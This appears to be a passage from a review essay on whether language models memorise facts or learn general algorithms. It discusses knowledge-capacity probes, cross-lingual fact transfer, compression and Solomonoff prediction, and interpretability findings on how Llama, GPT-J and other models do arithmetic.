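Researchers who test released models can't control the training data, but they can compare a far wider range of sizes. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, by Bojie Li of the AI assistant company Pine AI, compares facts a model has to store with skills it can apply to many problems. Li wrote 1,400 questions about facts ranging from well known to very obscure, and 1,311 remained after a check for ambiguity. Many ask when an institution was founded or what a little-known computer scientist works on. Even if a model narrows a founding year to a plausible 500-year range, it still needs about 9 bits of information to identify the year, and it can't get them by reasoning.

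Across 93 open-weight models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, parameter count accounted for 91% of the variance in accuracy. Each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points. In mixture-of-experts models, the total number of parameters predicted accuracy better (R² = 0.67) than the number used for each token (R² = 0.41), as would be expected if storage, rather than the amount of computation, limits accuracy.

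Li then asked whether newer models know more than older ones of the same size. On many benchmarks they clearly do better. A proposed "Densing Law" holds that the number of parameters needed for a given level of performance halves about every 3.5 months. If that were true of obscure facts, accuracy at a fixed size would rise by about 1.3 points a month. The tests that Li compared gave very different trends:

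| Test | What it measures | Models | Change per month at fixed size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li's questions | Facts, many of them obscure | 100 | +0.13 points |
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 10 | +0.03 points |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions in many subjects | 30 | +0.58 points |
| MMLU-Pro | A harder version of MMLU | 25 | +0.82 points |
| GPQA Diamond | Difficult science questions | 30 | +1.99 points |

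The 95% interval for Li's own questions runs from −0.04 to +0.33 points, so the data are consistent with no improvement. Between late 2023 and mid-2026, developers apparently found ways to get much more reasoning out of each parameter but no way to store many more rare facts in it. Letting models reason before answering raised accuracy on Li's questions by only 2.3 points on average, and the benefit disappeared on the most obscure ones.

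These findings fit a model that stores facts separately and reuses mechanisms for reasoning, but they don't show that models work this way. Scores on science questions could rise because the models reuse more subroutines, have learned more useful features, or were trained on more questions of that kind. The developers themselves reported the scores for the four standard benchmarks.

The study has other limits. A model that declines to answer gets the same score as one that lacks the knowledge, so models that often decline look smaller than they are. Five of the six models Li used to sort the questions by difficulty were also among the 93 in the main comparison, though leaving out each model in turn hardly changed the fit. Only a few of the models had a trillion parameters or more. When Li used the results to estimate a model's size from its score, the 90% range extended from about a third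 of the estimate to three times it.

An earlier version had more serious problems. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026) found in *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* that its scoring didn't match its description and that the estimated sizes of the largest models depended heavily on the penalty for wrong answers. In response, Li removed the penalty and cleaned up the questions. The estimates for individual models deserve more caution than the broad relationship between size and knowledge, which other studies have also found.

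Li's results also suggest what models drop. Models recalled names 30% of the time for obscure entities and 73% for prominent ones. For founding years, the figures were 26% and 47%. Text about a famous bridge repeats its name constantly but rarely gives the year it opened. Li concludes that a model's knowledge of a fact depends much more on how often its training text states that fact than on how famous the subject is. Models short of capacity therefore seem to lose rare facts first, which are the ones no shared rule could replace.

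### Sharing and duplication without a squeeze

Networks can also develop shared structure when they have room to spare. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) examines networks that memorize individual associations between items. The networks tended to arrange the items in a geometry that reflected broader relationships among them, although they could have stored each association separately, as in a lookup table. This happened in wide networks without weight decay or dropout. A lack of room didn't force the networks into the geometry, because the same set-up could fit the data as separate associations when the researchers froze the items' embeddings and trained only one layer in between.

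A network can also do the opposite and store the same fact twice when once would do. In *Beyond the Rosetta Stone*, Blum, Filippova and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on the births and deaths of invented people, described in two artificial languages. Each language had its own sentence templates and vocabulary, but names, cities and years were the same in both. Some facts appeared in both languages and the rest in only one. The researchers then asked the models about the single-language facts in the other language.

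All the networks learned to recall facts almost perfectly in the language they had seen them in, but their accuracy in the other language ranged from 40% to 100%. In the networks that did well, sentences expressing the same fact in different languages produced similar activations, while in those that did badly, the activations grouped sentences by language. Blum and colleagues scored this similarity and found that the score correlated with accuracy in the other language at more than 0.95. The networks settled into one pattern or the other early in training.

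Two properties of the data determined which pattern a network learned. The first is how well the language predicts the answer. If most texts in one language mention Madrid and most in the other mention Bern, knowing the language helps a network guess the city before it has learned anything about the person. When Blum and colleagues added new events that made the cities and years equally common in both languages, facts transferred better. When they added the same events so as to widen the differences, facts transferred worse.

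The second property is how easily the network can recognise the language. When tokens are whole words, a single word identifies it. When tokens are individual letters, the network has to combine several of them, and facts transferred better. To check that the language cue was responsible, the researchers wrote one language's templates in capitals and the other's in lower case. This made the languages easy to tell apart again, and transfer got worse.

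Blum and colleagues tried networks with a tenth and ten times the usual 2 million parameters, and size made no substantial difference to transfer between languages. This is weak evidence against capacity pressure, because none of the networks was under much of it. One dataset had 2,000 births and deaths. Specifying a city and a year for each takes about 11 bits, or roughly 22,500 bits in all. At 2 bits per parameter, even the smallest networks could store that nearly 18 times over, so a second copy for the other language took up little of their capacity. Training on ten times as many events didn't improve transfer either, but those events would still fill only a small part of the standard network's capacity.

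The experiment therefore shows that networks with room for two copies of a fact can unify them, but can also fail to. It doesn't show what they would do if two copies didn't fit. Larger models show some signs of the same influences. In four open models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, facts were more consistent between English and languages that shared more of its tokens, with an average correlation of 0.69. Claude 3.5 Haiku also has more overlap between languages than a smaller model does. This is hard to explain by limited capacity, which should affect the smaller model more.

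### When each route wins

Limited capacity can favour a shared subroutine only if the data contain a rule that many examples share. Invented birth dates and the founding years of obscure museums follow no useful rule. A network too small to store all such facts separately can pack them into fewer dimensions and neurons, but it still has to drop some, and it will tend to keep the ones that appear most often in the training data.

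Where a rule does exist, it has to cover enough cases to save more capacity than it uses, and the network has to be able to learn it from the training data. Jermyn's networks needed about ten occurrences of each feature to learn even the simplest regularities. More complicated ones can need far more data. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) trained GPT-2-style models on invented facts and found that the amount of training data required grows exponentially with the difficulty of the task.

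Training also has to find the rule, and limited storage can help or hinder this. On modular division, a small network memorises slowly and finds the rule first. But the small two-hop networks filled up with frequent answers and then couldn't learn the facts needed to derive them. The effect of size can also change during training. *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) reports that larger models did better on new problems at first, but that their predictions on these problems deteriorated faster with prolonged fine-tuning. Comparing the models at a single point in training could therefore suggest either that size helps generalisation or that it harms it.

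The capacity a shared rule needs depends on the architecture. An ordinary transformer may need two copies of its facts to answer a two-hop question, whereas a looped one can reuse a single copy if training gives it a suitable format. Other tasks avoid this duplication. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, training on comparisons of facts generalised where training on two-hop questions had not. To compare two people's ages, a network has to look up both, but neither lookup depends on the other's result, so the same layers can do both with one copy of the facts.

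Narrow layers favour packing features, while a small number of weights favours sharing mechanisms. Most of the experiments on size described here changed both limits at once, because they made networks smaller mainly by making them narrower. The capacity measurements by Morris and colleagues suggest a way to separate the two. A two-layer network of width 256 had 2.1 million parameters and stored 7.8 million bits, while an eight-layer network of width 128 had 1.9 million parameters and stored 6.5 million bits. Training pairs like this on data that contain both rules and arbitrary facts would show how halving the width affects networks with nearly the same storage capacity, though the experiment would also need to control for depth.

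## Why denser storage is not evidence of general algorithms

Narrow layers and limited storage are easy to confuse, and a tempting argument about language models depends on confusing them:

1. A language model knows far more than it seems to have room for.
2. It must therefore have compressed what it knows.
3. Compression means replacing a list of cases with the rule behind them.
4. The model must therefore have learned general algorithms.

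Evidence that a network is short of room usually concerns its width. If a layer with 4,096 dimensions represents a million features, or about 244 per dimension, overlapping directions can explain how they fit without any general rule. A general rule saves stored bits, so a shortage of room favors learning one only if the network is short of bits. The argument uses "room" to mean dimensions at first and bits later, but a network can be short of dimensions while it still has bits to spare.

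The argument still fails if we measure capacity in bits from the start. A model that runs out of bits can drop facts instead of finding rules, and any rules it finds may be narrow. Suppose a person's birth city could be any of 200, and people with French first names all come from 20 French cities. Learning this saves about 3.3 bits for each person with a French first name, but it doesn't give the model an algorithm for working out where anyone was born.

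### Full networks that have learned no rule

A network can use all its storage capacity without learning anything general. Morris and colleagues filled networks with random strings, which contain no rule to learn, and these networks reached one of the highest storage densities measured.

Learning a rule would lower storage density. If two networks of the same size can both produce every product in a times table, the one that has learned the rule for multiplication has more room left over than the one that has memorized the products.

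### Any number of names in two neurons

Counting neurons is even less informative, as a small hand-built network shows. The network recognises the full names on a list in which no first or last name occurs twice. Each first name gets its own score, and the matching last name gets the same score with the opposite sign. Marta gets +1 and Kowalski −1, Ivan gets +2 and Petrov −2, and Aiko gets +3 and Tanaka −3. These scores are the input weights of one neuron, and a second neuron has the same weights with their signs reversed. The network adds the two neurons' outputs and accepts the name if the total is below 1/2.

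| Input | Sum of scores | First neuron | Second neuron | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marta Kowalski | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0 | 0 | accept |
| Ivan Kowalski | 2 − 1 = 1 | 1 | 0 | reject |
| Ivan Tanaka | 2 − 3 = −1 | 0 | 1 | reject |

Adding another name to the list takes only another pair of scores, so two neurons are enough for a list of any length. Training can also find this solution, though often only with help.

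Longer lists need more precise weights. A list of n names needs n different scores, which take log₂ n bits each, or 3 bits for 8 names and about 20 for a million. A 16-bit weight has at most 65,536 possible values, so the method fails on lists longer than that. The network must also distinguish a sum of 0 from a sum of 1 even when the scores run into the thousands, so the same percentage error in the weights is more likely to cause a wrong answer on a long list.

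The list still takes as many bits as before. Specifying which of 1,000 last names goes with each of 1,000 first names takes about 8,530 bits, and the last names' scores, at 10 bits each, provide 10,000. The network has no rule for determining whether a new name belongs on the list, even though it looks extremely dense at 500 names per neuron. It doesn't use superposition either, because both neurons output zero for every name it accepts, so their outputs don't identify the name.

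### The case for compression as generalisation

A better argument starts from the link between prediction and compression, with everything measured in bits. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss et al., 2023) explains this link through arithmetic coding, which turns any predictive model into a file compressor. The compressed file takes about as many bits as the model's total loss on the text, so training a model to predict text also trains it to compress text.

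Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, from 1964, describes the ideal case. Solomonoff's predictor combines the forecasts of every possible program, giving a program of ℓ bits a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so short programs count most. For any program q and any data x,

−log₂ S(x) ≤ −log₂ q(x) + ℓ(q)

where S(x) is the probability the ideal predictor gives to the data, q(x) is the probability the program gives, and ℓ(q) is the program's length. Suppose a 2,000-bit program can perfectly predict an endless list of products. The ideal predictor then wastes at most 2,000 bits on the entire list, so it must eventually predict almost every new product correctly.

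This is the basis for the view that "a model that compresses well generalizes well", as Delétang and colleagues put it. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Generalization and Robustness via Data Compression* (2024) lists Jack Rae among those who have made similar arguments, and notes that Ilya Sutskever has used compression to explain why learning from unlabelled data works.

No real network can run every program, but Delétang and colleagues found that language models can also compress images and audio. Chinchilla 70B, a 70-billion-parameter model trained mainly on text, compressed patches of photographs to 48% of their original size and recorded speech to 21%. (The paper's abstract gives 43.4% and 16.4%.) PNG, which is designed for images, compressed the patches to 58.5%, and FLAC, which is designed for audio, compressed the speech to 30.3%.

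These figures leave out Chinchilla's weights, which are needed to decompress the files. The weights take up 140 gigabytes, and each dataset was 1 gigabyte, so including them makes the compressed data about 140 times the size of the original. By a two-part count like Grünwald's, Chinchilla would start to save space only after compressing about 150 gigabytes of text.

Prequential coding sends the training program instead of the weights. The sender and receiver start with identical untrained networks. The sender encodes a passage with the current network, the receiver decodes it, and both train their networks on it before going on to the next. The total length is the length of the training program plus the sum of the losses on all the passages, each measured before the network trains on that passage.

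Ordinary training works in much the same way when it lasts a single epoch, meaning one pass through the data. The network's loss on each passage is computed before it trains on that passage, so a stored copy can't help unless the text has duplicates. If the loss on new passages keeps falling, the network must be using something it learned from other text. With Allen-Zhu and Li's random biographies, by contrast, a new person's facts would always take at least 47.6 bits, however many people the network had already seen.

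Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that a model can reach "principled understanding", in which it stops relying on memorised facts and learns a compact circuit that connects them. As evidence, they cite grokking, during which networks typically become simpler by measures such as description length. *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning*, a review essay, gives a reason to expect this shift. A mechanism that helps with many examples gets more frequent and more consistent updates in training, so the network tends to learn it faster than it learns individual answers.

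### Arithmetic from a bag of heuristics

Language models' success on new text is good evidence that they reuse some of what they learn, but what they reuse can be narrow. For example, a new article about Paris repeats old facts about the city, so a model can predict parts of it from stored facts.

Heuristics can also work on new inputs. Suppose the answers to a set of sums are spread evenly over 1,000 numbers. A rule that predicts only whether the answer is odd or even saves one bit per sum, and a rule that places the answer within a range of 30 saves about five bits. Both reduce the loss on sums that were not in the training data. Enough such rules can together determine the exact answer, though none of them is a procedure for addition.

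In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found this kind of mechanism in four language models: Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. They used short prompts such as "226 − 68 =" with all four arithmetic operations. In Llama 3 8B, the numbers went up to 1,000, so that each was a single token. To find the circuit, they replaced one component's activations at a time with those from a different problem and measured the effect on the answer. The circuit in Llama 3 8B accounted for 96% of the model's performance on problems it could solve.

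A few attention heads in this circuit bring the numbers and the operation to the last position, where the MLPs in the second half of the model produce the answer. About 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of these 16 layers were enough for each operation. Nikankin and colleagues checked how well the problems that activated each neuron most strongly matched simple patterns, such as "the answer is between 150 and 180" or "the first number is even". They counted a neuron as a heuristic if the overlap was above 60%. By this standard, 91% of the 3,200 neurons for each operation were heuristics.

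Nikankin and colleagues then switched off all the neurons for one pattern at a time. Accuracy fell by an average of 29%, from 95%, on problems that fit the pattern, and by less on other problems. The model still solved many of the matching problems because several heuristics support each answer. In Pythia, switching off 25 neurons per layer, chosen from all the patterns that fit a problem, reduced accuracy almost to zero.

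The model's mistakes also fit this explanation. Problems that Llama 3 8B got wrong had more matching heuristics on average than problems it got right, but those heuristics gave slightly less total support to the correct answer. A general algorithm for subtraction wouldn't depend on whether enough partial heuristics supported the correct answer. However, Nikankin and colleagues chose the patterns by hand, and a neuron that fits one of them could also be part of a more systematic method.

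### Later evidence of more systematic addition

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) argues for such a method, addition by angles, which might also explain the digit sums in Claude 3.5 Haiku. It examines how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B add two numbers below 100. These models represent a number partly by its positions on four circles, and these positions repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. In GPT-J, attention heads bring the two numbers' positions together, the MLPs in layers 14 to 18 combine them into positions for the sum, and later layers turn these into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the "Clock" algorithm. They couldn't isolate the step that combines the positions, and they accept that the models may also use other methods.

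The two explanations may partly describe the same neurons. A neuron that is active whenever the answer ends in 5 fits one of Nikankin and colleagues' patterns, but it could also be responding to one point on the circle that repeats every 10 numbers. The whole mechanism would count as a general algorithm only if it worked reliably across its range, and GPT-J got only 80.5% of these sums right, though Llama 3.1 8B got 98%.

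*Modular Arithmetic* (Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2025) reports separate groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds digits. In one example, the model was adding 347 and 231 to get 578. When the researchers replaced the units group's activations with those from a sum ending in 3, the answer became 573. Across three models, such swaps changed the answer as intended in 7.5% to 68.5% of cases, depending on the model, the operation and the digit. The tests used only problems without carrying, which are the easiest to solve one digit at a time.

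The best evidence of a broadly useful operation comes from Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February, rather than counting around a circle of 12 months. It adds in the same way for weekdays, hours and plain numbers. Just 28 neurons in layer 18 do much of this addition, in groups that track the sum in cycles of different lengths, such as 2, 5 and 10. Switching off all 28 reduced accuracy on plain addition from 95% to 24%.

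Feucht and colleagues also moved the intermediate sum from one kind of question to another. When they moved it from a question about months to a plain addition problem, the model gave the number they predicted, or that number plus 100, more than 60% of the time. Even when the model named the wrong month, it had often added correctly, since moving the intermediate sum from these questions into a plain addition problem produced the right total in 63% of cases. The addition therefore works more widely than the step that turns a total into a month.

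### Tables of small circuits

Evidence of this kind has led some people to describe a language model as a giant lookup table whose entries are small circuits instead of answers. In this view, the model holds a huge number of shallow circuits in superposition, each suited to a narrow kind of input, and uses a few of them at a time. This would explain how a model can handle so many new inputs and still fail on a slight variation of a familiar problem.

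Storage capacity limits a model to fewer unrelated circuits than the geometry of superposition might suggest, because each circuit still needs its own bits. At 4 bits per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters can store 4 trillion bits, enough for 4 billion unrelated circuits of 1,000 bits each. A quadrillion circuits would have only 0.004 bits each, so most of them would have to share nearly all their parts.

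Shallow circuits can also combine to form a general algorithm. Written addition needs only a small table of digit sums and a rule for carrying. Applying them to one column after another gives the right answer for numbers of any length. A model that writes out its working can reuse small circuits in the same way. Knowing that a model consists of narrow parts is therefore not enough to tell how general its behaviour is, because that depends as much on how the model selects and combines them.

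### Reuse without generality

A mechanism is not necessarily general just because a model uses it in many places. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, uses digit sums in several kinds of text, but it may get them from a lookup table.

In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) found that models reuse heuristics too. They gave three Llama 3 models the same arithmetic problems written as symbols, word problems and Python code. In each model, a small set of neurons was important for all three formats. In the 8-billion-parameter model, nearly all the shared neurons for addition, subtraction and multiplication fitted one of Nikankin and colleagues' patterns, whichever format the problem was in.

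Naganna and colleagues then took problems that the model solved in one format but not in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful attempt into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions and 80% to 85% of the multiplications, while copying randomly chosen neurons corrected almost none. The copied activations came from late layers in a run where the model had already found the answer, so they may just have transferred that answer. But later layers evidently use these neurons the same way in each format.

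The model solved 96.9% of the multiplication problems when they were written as code, 75.4% as symbols and 65.3% as word problems, even though the three formats shared neurons.

### What would count as evidence

Three kinds of result would be evidence that a network has learned a general algorithm. One uses entropy, the average number of bits needed to specify an answer.

| Evidence | What it counts against | What it can miss |
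|---|---|---|
| The network stores far fewer bits than the total entropy of the answers taken separately | A complete table of answers | Narrow regularities save bits too, and a network with spare room can hold a rule and a table |
| The network succeeds on parts of the task that training systematically left out | Stored answers and heuristics specific to the trained parts | Some heuristics also cover the missing parts, and an unfamiliar format can make a real rule fail |
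| One intervention has the predicted effect in every use of the mechanism | Separate mechanisms for the uses tested | A shared heuristic or table can pass, and a second copy can make a general mechanism fail |

Counting bits is most useful as evidence against a lookup table when the table couldn't fit in the network's weights, as with the two-hop questions. It is little help with addition in Llama 3 8B. About half a million pairs of numbers have a sum of 1,000 or less, and listing all the answers takes about 5 million bits. The 3,200 neurons that Nikankin and colleagues identified for addition have about 39 million weights, which could hold the list many times over, so the evidence against a simple table has to come from what the neurons respond to.

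The second test depends on how researchers choose the missing cases. If they leave out sums at random, nearly every missing sum has close neighbours in the training data, and a heuristic based on ranges can answer it correctly. Leaving out every sum in which the first number ends in 7 is a harder test, because a network with a table of digit pairs would lack a whole row. Researchers can do this when they create the training data themselves, but they rarely know exactly which cases were missing from a large language model's training data.

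Longer problems also test whether a method extends beyond familiar cases. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) used a formula to predict how accuracy falls as the numbers in a sum get longer. The formula worked for a Gemini Flash model and a DeepSeek model but failed for Gemini Pro. Gemini Pro's errors were erratic, possibly because it uses different algorithms for different lengths. When the prompt made it follow a specific procedure one digit at a time, its errors fitted the formula too. High accuracy on both short and long sums could therefore come from several methods, each used for a different range of lengths.

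Failures can also be misleading. Language models sometimes answer a simplified version of a famous brainteaser with the solution to the original. *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* points out that such errors may be confined to problems that closely resemble the memorised one. A model could have a sound general method and still fail on those problems because the stored answer overrides it.

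The months experiment comes closest to passing the intervention test, because moving a sum from one task to another changed the answer as predicted. But Feucht and colleagues tested only questions that count forwards. They did not ask what month comes four months before July, or how many months separate July from September, so it is unclear whether the same 28 neurons would help answer those questions.
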